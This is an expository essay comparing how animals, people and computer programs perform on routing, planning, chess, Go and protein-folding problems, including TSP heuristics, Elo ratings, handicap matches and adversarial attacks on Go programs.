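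The model becomes impractical at around 20 flowers. After 65 trips among 20 flowers, swapping just two flowers could still shorten nearly all of the best routes that model bees had found. The model also fails on some layouts with fewer flowers. On one layout of ten flowers, none of five real bees settled on the shortest route, as the model predicted. On an easier layout, three of six real bees did, compared with about 80 per cent of model bees.

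Reynolds and colleagues had to adjust the strengthening factor to match real bees, which makes the agreement less impressive. A factor of 2 fitted the field results, but the flight-room results needed one closer to 1.1. They suggest that bees care more about short routes when distances are long. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

*Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* (2024) points out that it is also unclear how a bee would compare the total lengths of two trips. Mailly, Riotte-Lambert and Lihoreau (2025), in *How pollinator movement patterns emerge*, use a model that avoids this comparison. After each leg, the simulated bee updates that leg's value using the nectar it found and the distance between the sites. Repeated routes can then emerge without the bee measuring a whole trip.

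In both models, bees learn from many trips, whereas people in the laboratory usually see the whole map and draw one tour. When the researchers in the radar study removed a flower and put a new one elsewhere, the three bees they tracked kept visiting the empty place. One found the new flower and soon included it in a new shortest route, but the other two didn't find it in eight trips. The closest human counterpart is the Chilean championship, in which players tried each map about eight times and learned the length of every attempt.

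Some primates may learn gradually too. *Mild movement sequence repetition in five primate species* (2022) reports that lemurs and aye-ayes improved their routes with experience, while vervets and Japanese macaques took near-optimal routes from the start and did not improve.

### What a short route says about intelligence

The table compares the main experiments that reported how often animals used the shortest route.

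| Experiment | Sites | Animals | Does the nearest-site rule find the shortest route? | Trips on the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captive vervets, diamond | 4 | 4 | No | 77% of trips that returned |
| Wild vervets, first layout | 6 | 8 | No | 40% |
| Wild vervets, Z | 6 | 17 | No | 26% |
| Bumblebees, flight cage | 6 | 8 | No | 21% |
| Bumblebees, field | 5 | 7 | Yes | 27% |
| Hornets, square | 4 | 5 | Yes | 51% |

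These percentages are a poor way to rank the species, partly because those for insects include early trips when they were still finding the flowers. The layout also greatly affects the results. Teichroeb and Smeltzer mention that vervets in another experiment took the shortest route around a simple pentagon 91 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent on the Z.

If insects can find the shortest route through five or six sites, a person or machine that does so hasn't shown much intelligence. Small maps also make the human baseline less informative. On the 10-point maps of 1996, people's average gap was only 2.2 percentage points smaller than that of the nearest-site rule, and a perfect solver could beat people by only 3.8 points. On the 20-point maps, people beat the rule by 5.2 points, so larger maps distinguish solvers better. Researchers can also use small layouts on which simple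 rules fail, and should count how many attempts each solver needed.

### Food, rivals and risk

Animals have other goals besides saving distance, so a longer route isn't always a mistake. When researchers added a richer flower to a pentagon of flowers, bumblebees went to it first if this made the route 18 per cent longer, but not if it made the route 42 per cent longer. Judged by distance alone, the 18 per cent longer route would look like poor route-finding.

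Rivals also change which route is best. In Teichroeb's 2015 experiment, dominant vervets facing competitors often headed for a cluster of platforms, where they could take several pieces of food before others arrived. Subordinates never took cluster routes and more often went to the nearest platform. Going to the nearest platform makes sense for a monkey that may lose any food it leaves for later. But each animal visited only about three platforms on these trips, so it is hard to tell which rule the animals were following. The captive vervets that always went to the larger group first may also have been trying to get most of the food early.

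Some animals may have little reason to find a short route. Male bumblebees, which don't collect food for the colony, never settled on stable routes in a cage 3 m across, according to *Male bumblebees sustain mate-seeking by adjusting foraging to environmental conditions* (2026). Strict repetition of routes may also be less common than the best-known experiments suggest. Mailly and colleagues reviewed 86 sets of observations and experiments on various animals, and only 19 per cent reported strict repetition.

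## Models of rational shortcuts, and what more computation buys

A person who stops looking for a shorter tour may be right to stop, because further searching may take more effort than a shorter tour is worth. Some psychologists explain mental shortcuts in general this way. They call thinking *resource-rational* if it makes the best use of limited time and computation, taking into account the effort of thinking itself.

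### Counting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a person as

the h in H that maximises E[value of the result] − E[cost of thinking],

where H is the set of heuristics that the person's brain can carry out and E is the expected (average) value. The cost depends on how much time and mental effort the heuristic takes, and on what else the person could have done with them.

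For example, suppose a driver can think up tours whose lengths are equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 120 km. Each tour takes 45 seconds to think up, and each kilometre takes a minute to drive. If the driver considers N tours, the shortest will be 100 + 20/(N + 1) km on average.

| Tours considered | Average length of the shortest | Driving saved by the last one | Thinking plus driving |
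|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 km | – | 110.8 min |
| 2 | 106.7 km | 3.3 min | 108.2 min |
| 3 | 105.0 km | 1.7 min | 107.3 min |
| 4 | 104.0 km | 1.0 min | 107.0 min |
| 5 | 103.3 km | 0.7 min | 107.1 min |

The fifth tour saves 40 seconds of driving but takes 45 seconds to think up, so the driver should stop at four.

A driver who doesn't have to fix the number of attempts in advance can do better. If the best tour so far is 100 + d km long, one more attempt shortens it by d²/40 km on average. That saves more than the 45 seconds the attempt takes only if d is more than about 5.5, so the driver should accept the first tour shorter than 105.5 km. The average total time is then about 105.5 minutes. Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*, taking the first option that is good enough. According to Lieder and Griffiths, Caplin and colleagues showed in 2011 that satisficing is the best strategy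 for some problems in which information takes time or effort to get.

People don't do this calculation before a drive, and the theory doesn't require them to. Lieder and Griffiths propose that people have acquired good rules for most decisions through evolution, learning and childhood development, and simply apply them. A researcher using the theory specifies the problem, the available mental operations and the time and effort each takes, then works out the best method and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

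### Tests on planning

Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) tested the theory in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*. They hid the rewards along several possible routes and recorded which rewards people uncovered with the mouse before choosing a route, which made part of the planning visible. People changed how they planned from one kind of task to another, broadly as the optimal strategy required, and that strategy described their planning better than any single heuristic did. They also departed from it in systematic ways that the model didn't explain.

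*Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (2015) examined how far ahead people look when a path keeps splitting in two. Looking d steps ahead means comparing 2ᵈ paths with about d additions each, so someone who plans only every r steps needs about d × 2ᵈ/r additions per step. Looking three steps ahead at every step takes 24 additions. Looking four steps ahead takes 64, but planning only every third step brings the average down to about 21 per step. The people who looked further ahead did plan less often, as if everyone could do a similar number of computations per step. This is good evidence that people's computation is limited, but weaker evidence that they make the best use of it.

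People can also save effort by breaking a task into parts, as when someone plans a tour cluster by cluster. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, modelled people as choosing subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the result much worse. They analysed 11,117 tasks on networks and tested 806 people on 30 of these networks, chosen at random. The model matched people's subgoals better than two rival theories did, but a simple rule of choosing points that many of the shortest routes pass through matched them better still. The model explains why this rule works well, so the result fits the theory, but people could have learned the rule without weighing computation against results.

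Another way to save effort is to ignore details. *A space of goals* (2022) describes experiments by Ho and colleagues in which people had to get past obstacles on a grid and planned with a simplified mental picture of the grid.

Practice can change how much planning is worthwhile. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) fitted a search model to people's moves in a game where players try to get four pieces in a row. It found that stronger players looked further ahead, just as programs play better when they search more deeply. The effort of thinking is therefore not fixed even for one person, and a baseline from novices may be a poor guide to how experts perform.

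### Fitting the costs afterwards

Critics object that almost any behaviour looks rational if the researcher sees it before choosing how much time or effort to assume that thinking takes. For any number of tours a driver considers, some thinking time per tour makes it optimal to stop there. Stopping after two is optimal if each takes between 1.7 and 3.3 minutes to think up, and stopping after six is optimal if each takes between 21 and 29 seconds.

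The theory can still be tested, because a cost estimated in one situation has to predict behaviour in another. Suppose the first driver's cost is two minutes per tour. If the possible lengths now range from 100 to 180 km, the theory predicts that the driver will consider five tours instead of two. Stopping at two would be evidence against it.

Lieder and Griffiths describe a case in which people failed such a test. In a common experiment, people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and earn more the faster they give correct answers. Bogacz and colleagues calculated how much evidence people should gather before each answer if they want to earn the most per second. Holmes and Cohen found that people gathered more than this, which is surprising because psychologists have often concluded that people think too little. A defender could still argue that people also want to avoid the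 embarrassment of being wrong, but would need separate evidence for that.

The route-drawing experiments haven't tested the theory this strictly. The WeChat players drew quickly when prizes rewarded quantity, as a resource-rational person would, but everyone faced the same prizes. To test the theory, researchers would have to vary the reward for shorter tours and predict in advance how much more time people would take.

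### Finding the best shortcut may be intractable

Iris van Rooij has long argued that many theories credit people with solving problems that no brain could solve exactly. Resource-rational analysis partly answers this by assuming only methods that people can carry out, but choosing the best of those methods is also an optimisation problem. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, including van Rooij, argued in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021) that adapting a set of simple heuristics to an environment is itself intractable, even if the heuristics only have to reach a modest standard.

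Testing every possible heuristic quickly becomes impractical as the number of design choices grows. A heuristic with 30 yes-or-no choices has about a billion versions, and testing one a second would take 34 years. With 40 choices, it would take about 35,000 years. As with tours, though, a large number of possibilities doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Intractability results also concern methods that must succeed in every environment, while evolution only had to find something that worked in the environments our ancestors lived in.

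Lieder and Griffiths expect people's heuristics to be imperfect because the evolution and learning that produced them were limited. They therefore also define a weaker standard, the best heuristic given the limited information available about the environment.

If human heuristics are imperfect even by human standards, a machine could beat people either by using a better shortcut that takes no more computation than theirs, or by doing far more computation because each step takes fewer resources.

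### Error and running time on the TSP

The TSP is a good place to measure what computation buys, because researchers have timed so many heuristics on it. Johnson and McGeoch (1995), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem: A Case Study in Local Optimization*, reported results for random maps of up to a million cities on a single 150 MHz processor. Besides nearest neighbour, the main methods were:

- **Greedy:** add the shortest available leg anywhere on the map, as long as no city gets a third leg and no loop closes early.
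- **2-opt:** start from a greedy tour, remove two legs and reconnect the pieces the other way if that is shorter. Repeat until no such change helps.
- **3-opt:** do the same with up to three legs at a time.
- **Lin–Kernighan:** try longer chains of changes, some of which make the tour temporarily longer.

Johnson and McGeoch compared each tour with a lower bound, the solution to the relaxed problem that Concorde starts from. On random maps the shortest tour is usually 0.6 to 0.8 per cent longer than this bound, and the figures in the table are adjusted for the difference. The human figures come from Dry and colleagues' Adelaide experiment, in which the largest maps had 120 cities. The last row gives results for Keld Helsgaun's stronger version of Lin–Kernighan, taken from Johnson and McGeoch's 2002 chapter in *The Traveling Salesman Problem and Its Variations*.

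| Solver | Gap, 100 cities | Time, 100 cities | Gap, 1 million cities | Time, 1 million cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 25% | under 0.01 s | 22% | 2 min |
| Greedy | 19% | under 0.01 s | 13% | 6 min |
| People in Adelaide | about 11% | about 3 min | – | – |
| 2-opt | 4% | 0.03 s | 4% | 16 min |
| 3-opt | 2% | 0.04 s | 2% | 18 min |
| Lin–Kernighan | 1% | 0.06 s | 1% | 44 min |
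| Helsgaun's solver | under 0.2% (1,000 cities) | 18 s (1,000 cities, faster computer) | – | – |

On maps of 100 cities, people did better than the greedy method and much worse than 2-opt. Even on a computer from the 1990s, 2-opt was about 6,000 times faster than people, though their time includes dragging the mouse. Christofides' method guarantees a tour no more than 50 per cent longer than the shortest one, but its tours averaged about 9 per cent longer, roughly the same as people's.

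The WeChat players also had a gap of 11 per cent, but their result isn't directly comparable with the Adelaide group's because their maps had only 24 cities. The nearest-neighbour method had an average gap of 11.5 per cent on the 20-point maps of 1996 and 25 per cent on the Adelaide group's 100-city maps, so a gap of 11 per cent is a much better result with 100 cities than with 24.

2-opt is fast partly because it also takes shortcuts. A change can shorten the tour only if at least one new leg is shorter than the old leg it replaces at the same city. When the program looks for a new leg from a city, it can therefore ignore any city farther away than the current neighbour, and in practice it considers only the 20 nearest. It also skips cities where it has already failed to find an improvement, unless one of their legs has changed since. As a result, its running time grows only slightly faster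 than the number of cities.

### Repeating a search or improving its result

A solver with time left over can start again and keep the best tour, or it can try to improve the tour it has. *Iterated Lin–Kernighan* does the second. It makes a random change to four legs of its best tour, runs Lin–Kernighan on the result and keeps the new tour if it is shorter. On random maps of 1,000 cities, Johnson and McGeoch reported these results:

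| Method | Above the lower bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lin–Kernighan, one run | 2.01% | 0.8 s |
| Best of 100 runs | 1.41% | 48 s |
| Best of 1,000 runs | 1.29% | 478 s |
| Iterated, 100 rounds | 1.25% | 5 s |
| Iterated, 1,000 rounds | 0.91% | 40 s |

Repeatedly improving one tour for five seconds gave a slightly better result than eight minutes of starting again. With 10,000 cities, the best of 10,000 separate runs took 20 hours and was worse than the tour the iterated method found in about three minutes. On a large map, good and bad luck tend to cancel out within each run, so separate runs produce tours of similar length and choosing the best one helps little. On maps of 100 cities, the two approaches did about equally well. Likewise, the best of many human tours can be nearly optimal on a 24-city map, but choosing the best would probably work much less well with 1,000 cities.

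Running a solver repeatedly also gains little when it keeps producing much the same tour. Yan and colleagues compared a neural network trained only by reinforcement learning with one trained on optimal tours. Keeping the best of 100 tours changed the first network's results much less, because reinforcement learning had concentrated it on a narrow set of tours.

Even for the best methods, more computation eventually brings almost no improvement. On maps of 10,000 cities, running Helsgaun's solver for ten times as many rounds took five times as long and shortened the average tour by about 0.01 per cent. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Traveling Salesman Problem on TSP-10k* (2026), a table of published results, ranked LKH-3, a later version of that solver, first for 10,000-city maps. The best solver that used a neural network produced tours 2.7 per cent longer than LKH-3's.

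### Different costs call for different shortcuts

A shortcut that is best for someone who must stop early can be a poor choice for someone with time to continue. Johnson and McGeoch found an example when they compared starting tours for 2-opt and 3-opt. The Clarke–Wright method begins with a separate return trip from one central city to each of the others, then merges the trips where doing so saves the most distance. For 1,000 cities, its tours are shorter than greedy ones, but 2-opt and 3-opt end with longer tours when they start from them.

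| Starting method | Before improvement | After 2-opt | After 3-opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke–Wright | 11.4% | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Greedy | 17.6% | 4.9% | 3.1% |

(The percentages are relative to the lower bound.) Johnson and McGeoch suggest that a good starting tour may leave the next stage too few flaws it can fix. Clarke–Wright is the better choice for a solver with time for only one pass, and greedy is better for one with a fraction of a second more.

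People and computers differ in much the same way. People see the outline of a map or its clusters with almost no effort but are slow to compare hundreds of distances, which a computer does quickly. Starting from a greedy tour of 100 cities, 2-opt makes only about 19 changes, but it has to check many more to find them. Some of the difference between people and 2-opt may also come from the rules of the task. The WeChat game ended each attempt as soon as the player had visited every city, so players could not revise a finished tour and might have done better if they could.

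People and programs use different shortcuts, so different maps can be hard for them. People generally do well when cities form clear clusters, but the hardest map for Johnson and McGeoch's programs had 3,795 cities packed into tight clusters. Lin–Kernighan's tours of it were 8.4 per cent above the lower bound, and more than two hours of the iterated method reduced this only to 4.8 per cent. A likely reason is that a city's 20 nearest neighbours were all in its own cluster, so the program rarely tried legs to other clusters. When the researchers gave it 40 neighbours per city, spread over all four directions, a single run of Lin–Kernighan came within 3.9 per cent, closer than the iterated method had come in more than two hours with the original neighbours.

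How much a solver gains from faster computation depends on how much the solution could still improve when people stopped searching. If thinking up a tour took the driver a millionth as long, it would be worth considering about 3,650 tours on average instead of fewer than four. The total time would fall by about 5 per cent, from 105.5 minutes to just over 100. If the possible tour lengths ranged from 100 to 1,000 km, the same speedup would save 27 per cent.

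On ordinary maps, people stop when a little more computation would still shorten their tours considerably. With 100 cities, a computer can go from people's 11 per cent above the optimum to 1 per cent in a fraction of a second, which leaves only one percentage point to gain. Large improvements continue for longer when the distances between cities are random numbers, which no map could show. With 1,000 cities of this kind, greedy tours were 170 per cent above the lower bound, 3-opt tours 33 per cent and Lin–Kernighan tours 3.5 per cent. A thousand rounds of the iterated method reduced this to 1.1 per cent, and 10,000 rounds to 0.55 per cent. Nobody has measured people on such instances, but without a map to look at, they would probably stop much further from the optimum.

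## Ratings in chess and Go as a measure of room above people

In the travelling salesman problem (TSP), the optimality gap measures how much longer a person's route is than the shortest possible one, which shows how much room is left above that person. Chess and Go have no equivalent measure, because nobody knows how to play either game perfectly from the start. Generalised to boards of any size, both games are at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder. Theorists have proved that no polynomial-time method can always find the right move in generalised chess, whereas the equivalent claim for the TSP is still a conjecture.

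Chess and Go matter here because many people once thought that the best human players came close to perfect play. *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses the games to answer the complexity objection. It quotes Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the chess program Rybka, on top grandmasters: "I am surprised how far they are from perfection." Comparing ratings is the usual way to measure that distance.

### What a rating difference predicts

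An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score in a game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores.

Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with the 3358 rating of Komodo, a leading chess program (or *engine*) in 2016. The difference is 476, and 10^(−476/400) ≈ 0.065, so Komodo's expected score is 1/1.065 ≈ 0.94. Gwern concludes that Komodo would win about 94 per cent of games. But draws count as half points, so Komodo could also average 0.94 points per game by winning 88 games in 100 and drawing the other 12.

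The difference matters in a short match. If every game had a winner, Carlsen would win about one in 500 five-game matches. If Komodo won 88 per cent of games and drew the rest, Carlsen would never win a match. He would tie only by drawing all five games, which would happen in about one in 40,000 matches.

### Separate pools

Carlsen's rating in December 2026 was 2804, his lowest since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind. A post by Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives the engine Stockfish 18 ratings of 4093 and 3829 on two lists, both for chess variants that shuffle the starting positions of some pieces.

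The first figure implies that Carlsen would score about one point in 1,670 games against Stockfish, and the second implies one point in 366. Neither prediction means much, because the formula uses only differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every engine on a list would not change any prediction about games between engines. The gap between engines and people is meaningful only if enough games connect the two groups.

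Stockfish's developers say in their FAQ that rating it on the human scale has become virtually impossible, because people can't win or draw often enough and a reliable figure would take tens of thousands of games.

The spacing of ratings can also differ between lists. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on several engines, noted that two engine lists roughly agreed around 3500 but differed by perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines at the level of strong amateurs. Kaufman attributed this to the lists' statistical methods.

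### How draws hide differences

Suppose the better of two engines wins three games for every one it loses. The rating difference still depends on how often they draw:

| Share of draws | Better engine's score | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 191 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 89 |
| 90% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 98% | 50.5% | 3 |

Top chess engines draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position if they have plenty of time. Organisers of engine matches therefore choose openings that give one side an advantage, and have the engines play each opening twice, once from each side.

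The Top Chess Engine Championship ends each season with a long match between two finalists. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the finals Stockfish has won. In early 2018 it beat Houdini with 20 wins, 78 draws and 2 losses. In early 2026 it beat Reckless with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. Both matches ended 59–41, which corresponds to a rating difference of 63 points, although Stockfish won ten games for each loss in the first match and fewer than two in the second.

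That doesn't show that Reckless was a closer rival than Houdini. If an opening strongly favours White, each engine may win its game as White, which adds a win and a loss without showing which engine is better. Developers therefore also count pairs of games. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gains up to 44 points over version 18 in its developers' tests and wins more than three times as many pairs as it loses.

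### Playing without a rook

A handicap brings engines and people back into the same games. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself, and its contributors have built versions for games in which it starts without one or more pieces. Some results:

| Date | Leela plays without | Opponents | Time per player | Leela's wins | Draws | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
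| Reported January 2025 | a knight | Grandmaster Awonder Liang | mostly 3 minutes | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| February to December 2025 | a rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 minutes | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| 29 November 2025 | a rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes | 18 | 8 | 5 |

Players also gained 30 seconds per move in the 90-minute games and 2 seconds per move in most of the faster ones. Liang's result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), and the others come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

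These results are a better measure of human error than the rating lists. No strong player doubts that an extra rook wins from the starting position, though nobody has proved it. If it does, a person who starts a rook ahead and doesn't win has made at least one mistake that changed the outcome. In the Jerusalem tournament, people failed to win 26 of the 31 rook-odds games, even though they had at least an hour and a half each and were playing for prize money. The top grandmasters failed to win 50 of their 59 faster games.

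The Elo formula can also turn these results into a rating on the human scale. In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent, against players with an average rating of 2166. A score of 71 per cent corresponds to a lead of 155 points, so Leela without a rook performed like a person rated 2321. This estimate may be too low, since most of the players were aged 12 to 23 and probably stronger than their ratings. Leela also tends to accept an early draw when the opening goes badly for it, and weaker players were happy to take one.

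In the fast games, the same calculation gives 2909. Most of the difference of almost 600 points must come from the human players, because Leela also moved at blitz speed in Jerusalem. A human baseline for chess therefore depends heavily on the time limit. Liang lost six and drew four of the ten games at three minutes, but won one and drew three of the four slower games. In January 2025, grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight slow games against Leela, which started each game without a knight. He led 4–3 before the last game, so he could no longer lose the match, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Kaufman, who runs the handicap bots on home computers, estimates that in slow games a person needs a rating of about 2400 to break even when Leela starts without a rook, and about 2600 when it starts without a knight.

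*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that even Nakamura, joint second in the world rankings, lost a match 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela played without a rook. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat a version of Leela that starts without its queen, while the person starts without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried, with about three minutes per player. Only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, winning 20 to 14 after losing more games than he won on his first day.

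Handicap results partly measure an engine's skill at making people err, which would not help it against a perfect opponent. Leela's handicap versions steer toward complicated positions where people make mistakes. An engine that assumed perfect replies would evaluate every move as losing when it was down a rook, and might play moves that are easier to answer.

Stockfish's developers estimated in 2020 that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, would be on par with the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time. If the champion had two hours, the engine would have about seven seconds for the whole game.

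### Handicap stones in Go

In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game begins. In an even game, the player who moves second usually receives about 7 points as compensation, so a full extra move is worth roughly 14 points at the start.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. In January 2018 the Tencent program Fine Art beat Ke even though he had a two-stone head start. Lee played his farewell match in December 2019 against the Korean program HanDol. He lost the even game and won one of the two games in which he had a two-stone head start.

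With a two-stone handicap, a retiring former champion was roughly level with one program in 2019, though a split over two games is very weak evidence. Go professionals had often guessed that they would need about three or four stones against a perfect player. The handicap games are consistent with that guess, and they show that programs have already gained a good part of the lead over professionals that it allows.

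### Counting mistakes

Computers have worked out the result of perfect play in every chess position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In these positions, researchers can identify mistakes without relying on an engine's estimate. A mistake is a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, applied this to positions from several million human games. They measured a position's difficulty partly by the share of its legal moves that are mistakes. If 3 of 12 legal moves throw away a win, the share is 0.25. Difficulty predicted human mistakes much better than the player's rating or remaining time did. Strong players still err in solved positions, and their error rate depends heavily on which positions a researcher picks, just as the human baseline on the TSP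 depends on which maps are used.

For positions with more pieces, and for nearly all of Go, moves have to be judged using a strong program. Gwern cites Choi and colleagues (2021), who found that Go professionals lose about 1.2 percentage points of winning probability per move. Over a hundred moves this would add up to more than 100 points, but a player regains some of it when the opponent makes mistakes.

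How often people match a program's first choice is a less useful measure, because several moves are often equally good. Top grandmasters rarely matched Rybka on more than 55 per cent of moves, and the network in AlphaGo Zero predicted only about 51 per cent of expert moves in Go. Gwern infers from the second figure that experts find the best move half the time or less, but some of the moves the network failed to predict may have been just as good.

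Top chess players still make large mistakes, especially when they are short of time. In the ninth game of the 2026 world championship match, both players ran very low on time. Javokhir Sindarov was close to beating the champion, Gukesh D, until a blunder on move 32 made the position equal again (Lichess, *WCC 2026 Round 9*, 2026).

People have also improved since strong programs appeared, so the professional games of 2015 weren't the human limit. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a program to estimate the winning probability after each human move and after the program's own choice in the same position. The quality of human moves rose markedly after superhuman programs arrived. Professionals also played more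 moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves were better than earlier new moves.

Some of the gain may come from memorising openings that programs recommend. Using a program to score play also slightly favours players who copy its style, even where that style is no better than the old one. Still, the human baseline in Go rose within a few years, even among players who already trained full-time.

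### What more computation buys

Chess players used to estimate that doubling an engine's speed was worth about 70 rating points. In a March 2026 forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass puts the gain for today's top engines at almost zero. Draws account for part of that decline, but some of it is real.

In a test on rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* page, each engine played itself, with two seconds for one side and one second for the other. The last column is calculated from the score and the share of draws.

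| Engine | Score with double time | Draws | Rating gain | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon 2.0 | 59.8% | 73.4% | 68 | about 7 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 57.4% | 75.8% | 52 | about 4 |
| Stockfish 14 | 55.4% | 84.1% | 38 | about 5 |

The strongest engine gained the fewest points, but its version with more time still won five games for every loss. Adam Hair observed the same thing in an older forum thread, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* When he left out draws, the rating gain from each doubling of time shrank much less as play improved.

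The rating gain from each doubling of search does seem to shrink, though. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* describes more than 110,000 games in which engines examined a fixed number of positions per move. Stockfish needed fewer than 1,000 positions to beat an average club player and fewer than 100,000 to match the best people. Each further doubling added less, until the rating curve was almost flat. Only a few hundred games used the largest searches, so the flat part is the least certain.

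Smaller tests can mislead. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, halving Stockfish's time lowered its rating by only 14 points over 100 games. Even if 80 of those games were draws, chance could easily shift the result by 30 points in either direction.

Better methods have mattered at least as much as faster computers. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. If 100,000 positions now give similar strength, better software has cut the computation needed by a factor of several hundred thousand. Software has continued to improve, and Stockfish's developers estimate that version 17, from 2024, could analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality.

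Training and search have both greatly raised the ratings of Go programs. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, on the paper's own scale. Without search, playing the move its trained network ranked highest, AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,055. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739 with search.

The returns to computation are easier to measure in a game without draws. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play one such game, Hex. A program with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of the games. This held over a wide range of computing budgets, and the gains stopped only when the programs were playing nearly perfectly on the small boards in the study. At least in a simple game, each doubling can therefore keep bringing large gains until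 then.

### The rating of a perfect player

One possible measure of the total headroom in chess is the gap between Carlsen's rating and that of a perfect player. Kai Laskos guessed in an old forum thread, *Doubling of time control*, that doubling an engine's time would stop helping at a rating of about 3700 to 3800, when nearly all games against itself would be draws. Stockfish 18 is above that range on both lists mentioned earlier, but those lists use other variants of chess and other rating pools, so they neither confirm nor refute the guess.

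A perfect chess player may not have a single rating. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, a perfect player would never lose from the starting position, but it could win only when its opponent made a mistake. If it beat Stockfish in 2 games out of 100 and drew the rest, its rating would be 7 points higher than Stockfish's. If it won 20, its rating would be 70 points higher. The result would depend on the openings, the time limit, and how the perfect player chose among moves that all lead to a draw. A player that chose among them at random would let weak opponents draw, and could end up with a lower rating than Stockfish without ever making a mistake.

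So there may be very little room for better results than today's engines get from a balanced start. The room above people is clearer, because people fail to win games that they begin with a decisive advantage. We can use these failures to measure how far people are from perfect play without knowing how far the engines are from it.

### Weak programs that beat strong ones

Go programs turned out to be much further from perfect play than their results against professionals suggested. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games when KataGo was running at settings far beyond human strength.

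The attacking program otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs can beat it. Its main trick is to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked against other strong programs that Wang's group hadn't trained it on. Giving KataGo far more search made the attack less reliable but didn't stop it. A strong amateur on the team learned the trick and consistently beat top programs without computer help during the games.

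The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats an amateur who doesn't know the attacker's trick, and that same amateur beats the attacker. Elo ratings can't fit all three results, because they give each player a single number. The attacker's score of 97 per cent against KataGo implies that it is about 600 points stronger, which would mean it could beat any amateur easily. A high rating therefore only describes play against the kinds of opponents the player was rated against.

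The weakness has been hard to remove. Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* One trained KataGo on hand-made positions containing such rings, another trained it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and the third replaced its network with one of a different design. Some defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood new attackers trained against the defended program, and most of the reliable new attacks again relied on a ring. A person who didn't know the trick would still have lost to any of the defended programs.

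## People and programs compared on open optimisation problems

Routing, packing and scheduling problems have no opponent who can exploit a solver's weaknesses, so results on them should be easier to interpret than Elo ratings. But the best possible result on a large instance is often unknown, as it is in chess. Studies therefore usually compare people with a program instead, and the outcome depends on which program they use and what help the people had.

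### Two games played by the public

In Foldit, an online game from the University of Washington, players try to fold a protein's chain of amino acids into the shape it takes in nature. Their score rises as the estimated energy of the shape falls. Finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in simplified models. In 2010 Seth Cooper and colleagues reported in *Nature* on ten puzzles whose true structures weren't yet public. The players' best shapes clearly beat those of Rosetta, a leading protein-folding program, on five of the ten and were about as good on three.

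The game gave players parts of Rosetta that tidied up small details automatically, so they could concentrate on large changes, including ones that lowered the score at first. The comparison was therefore between Rosetta alone and Rosetta guided by the best of thousands of people.

Players later wrote and shared small programs, called recipes, that automated their moves. One of the most popular closely resembled an unpublished algorithm that Rosetta's developers had been working on separately.

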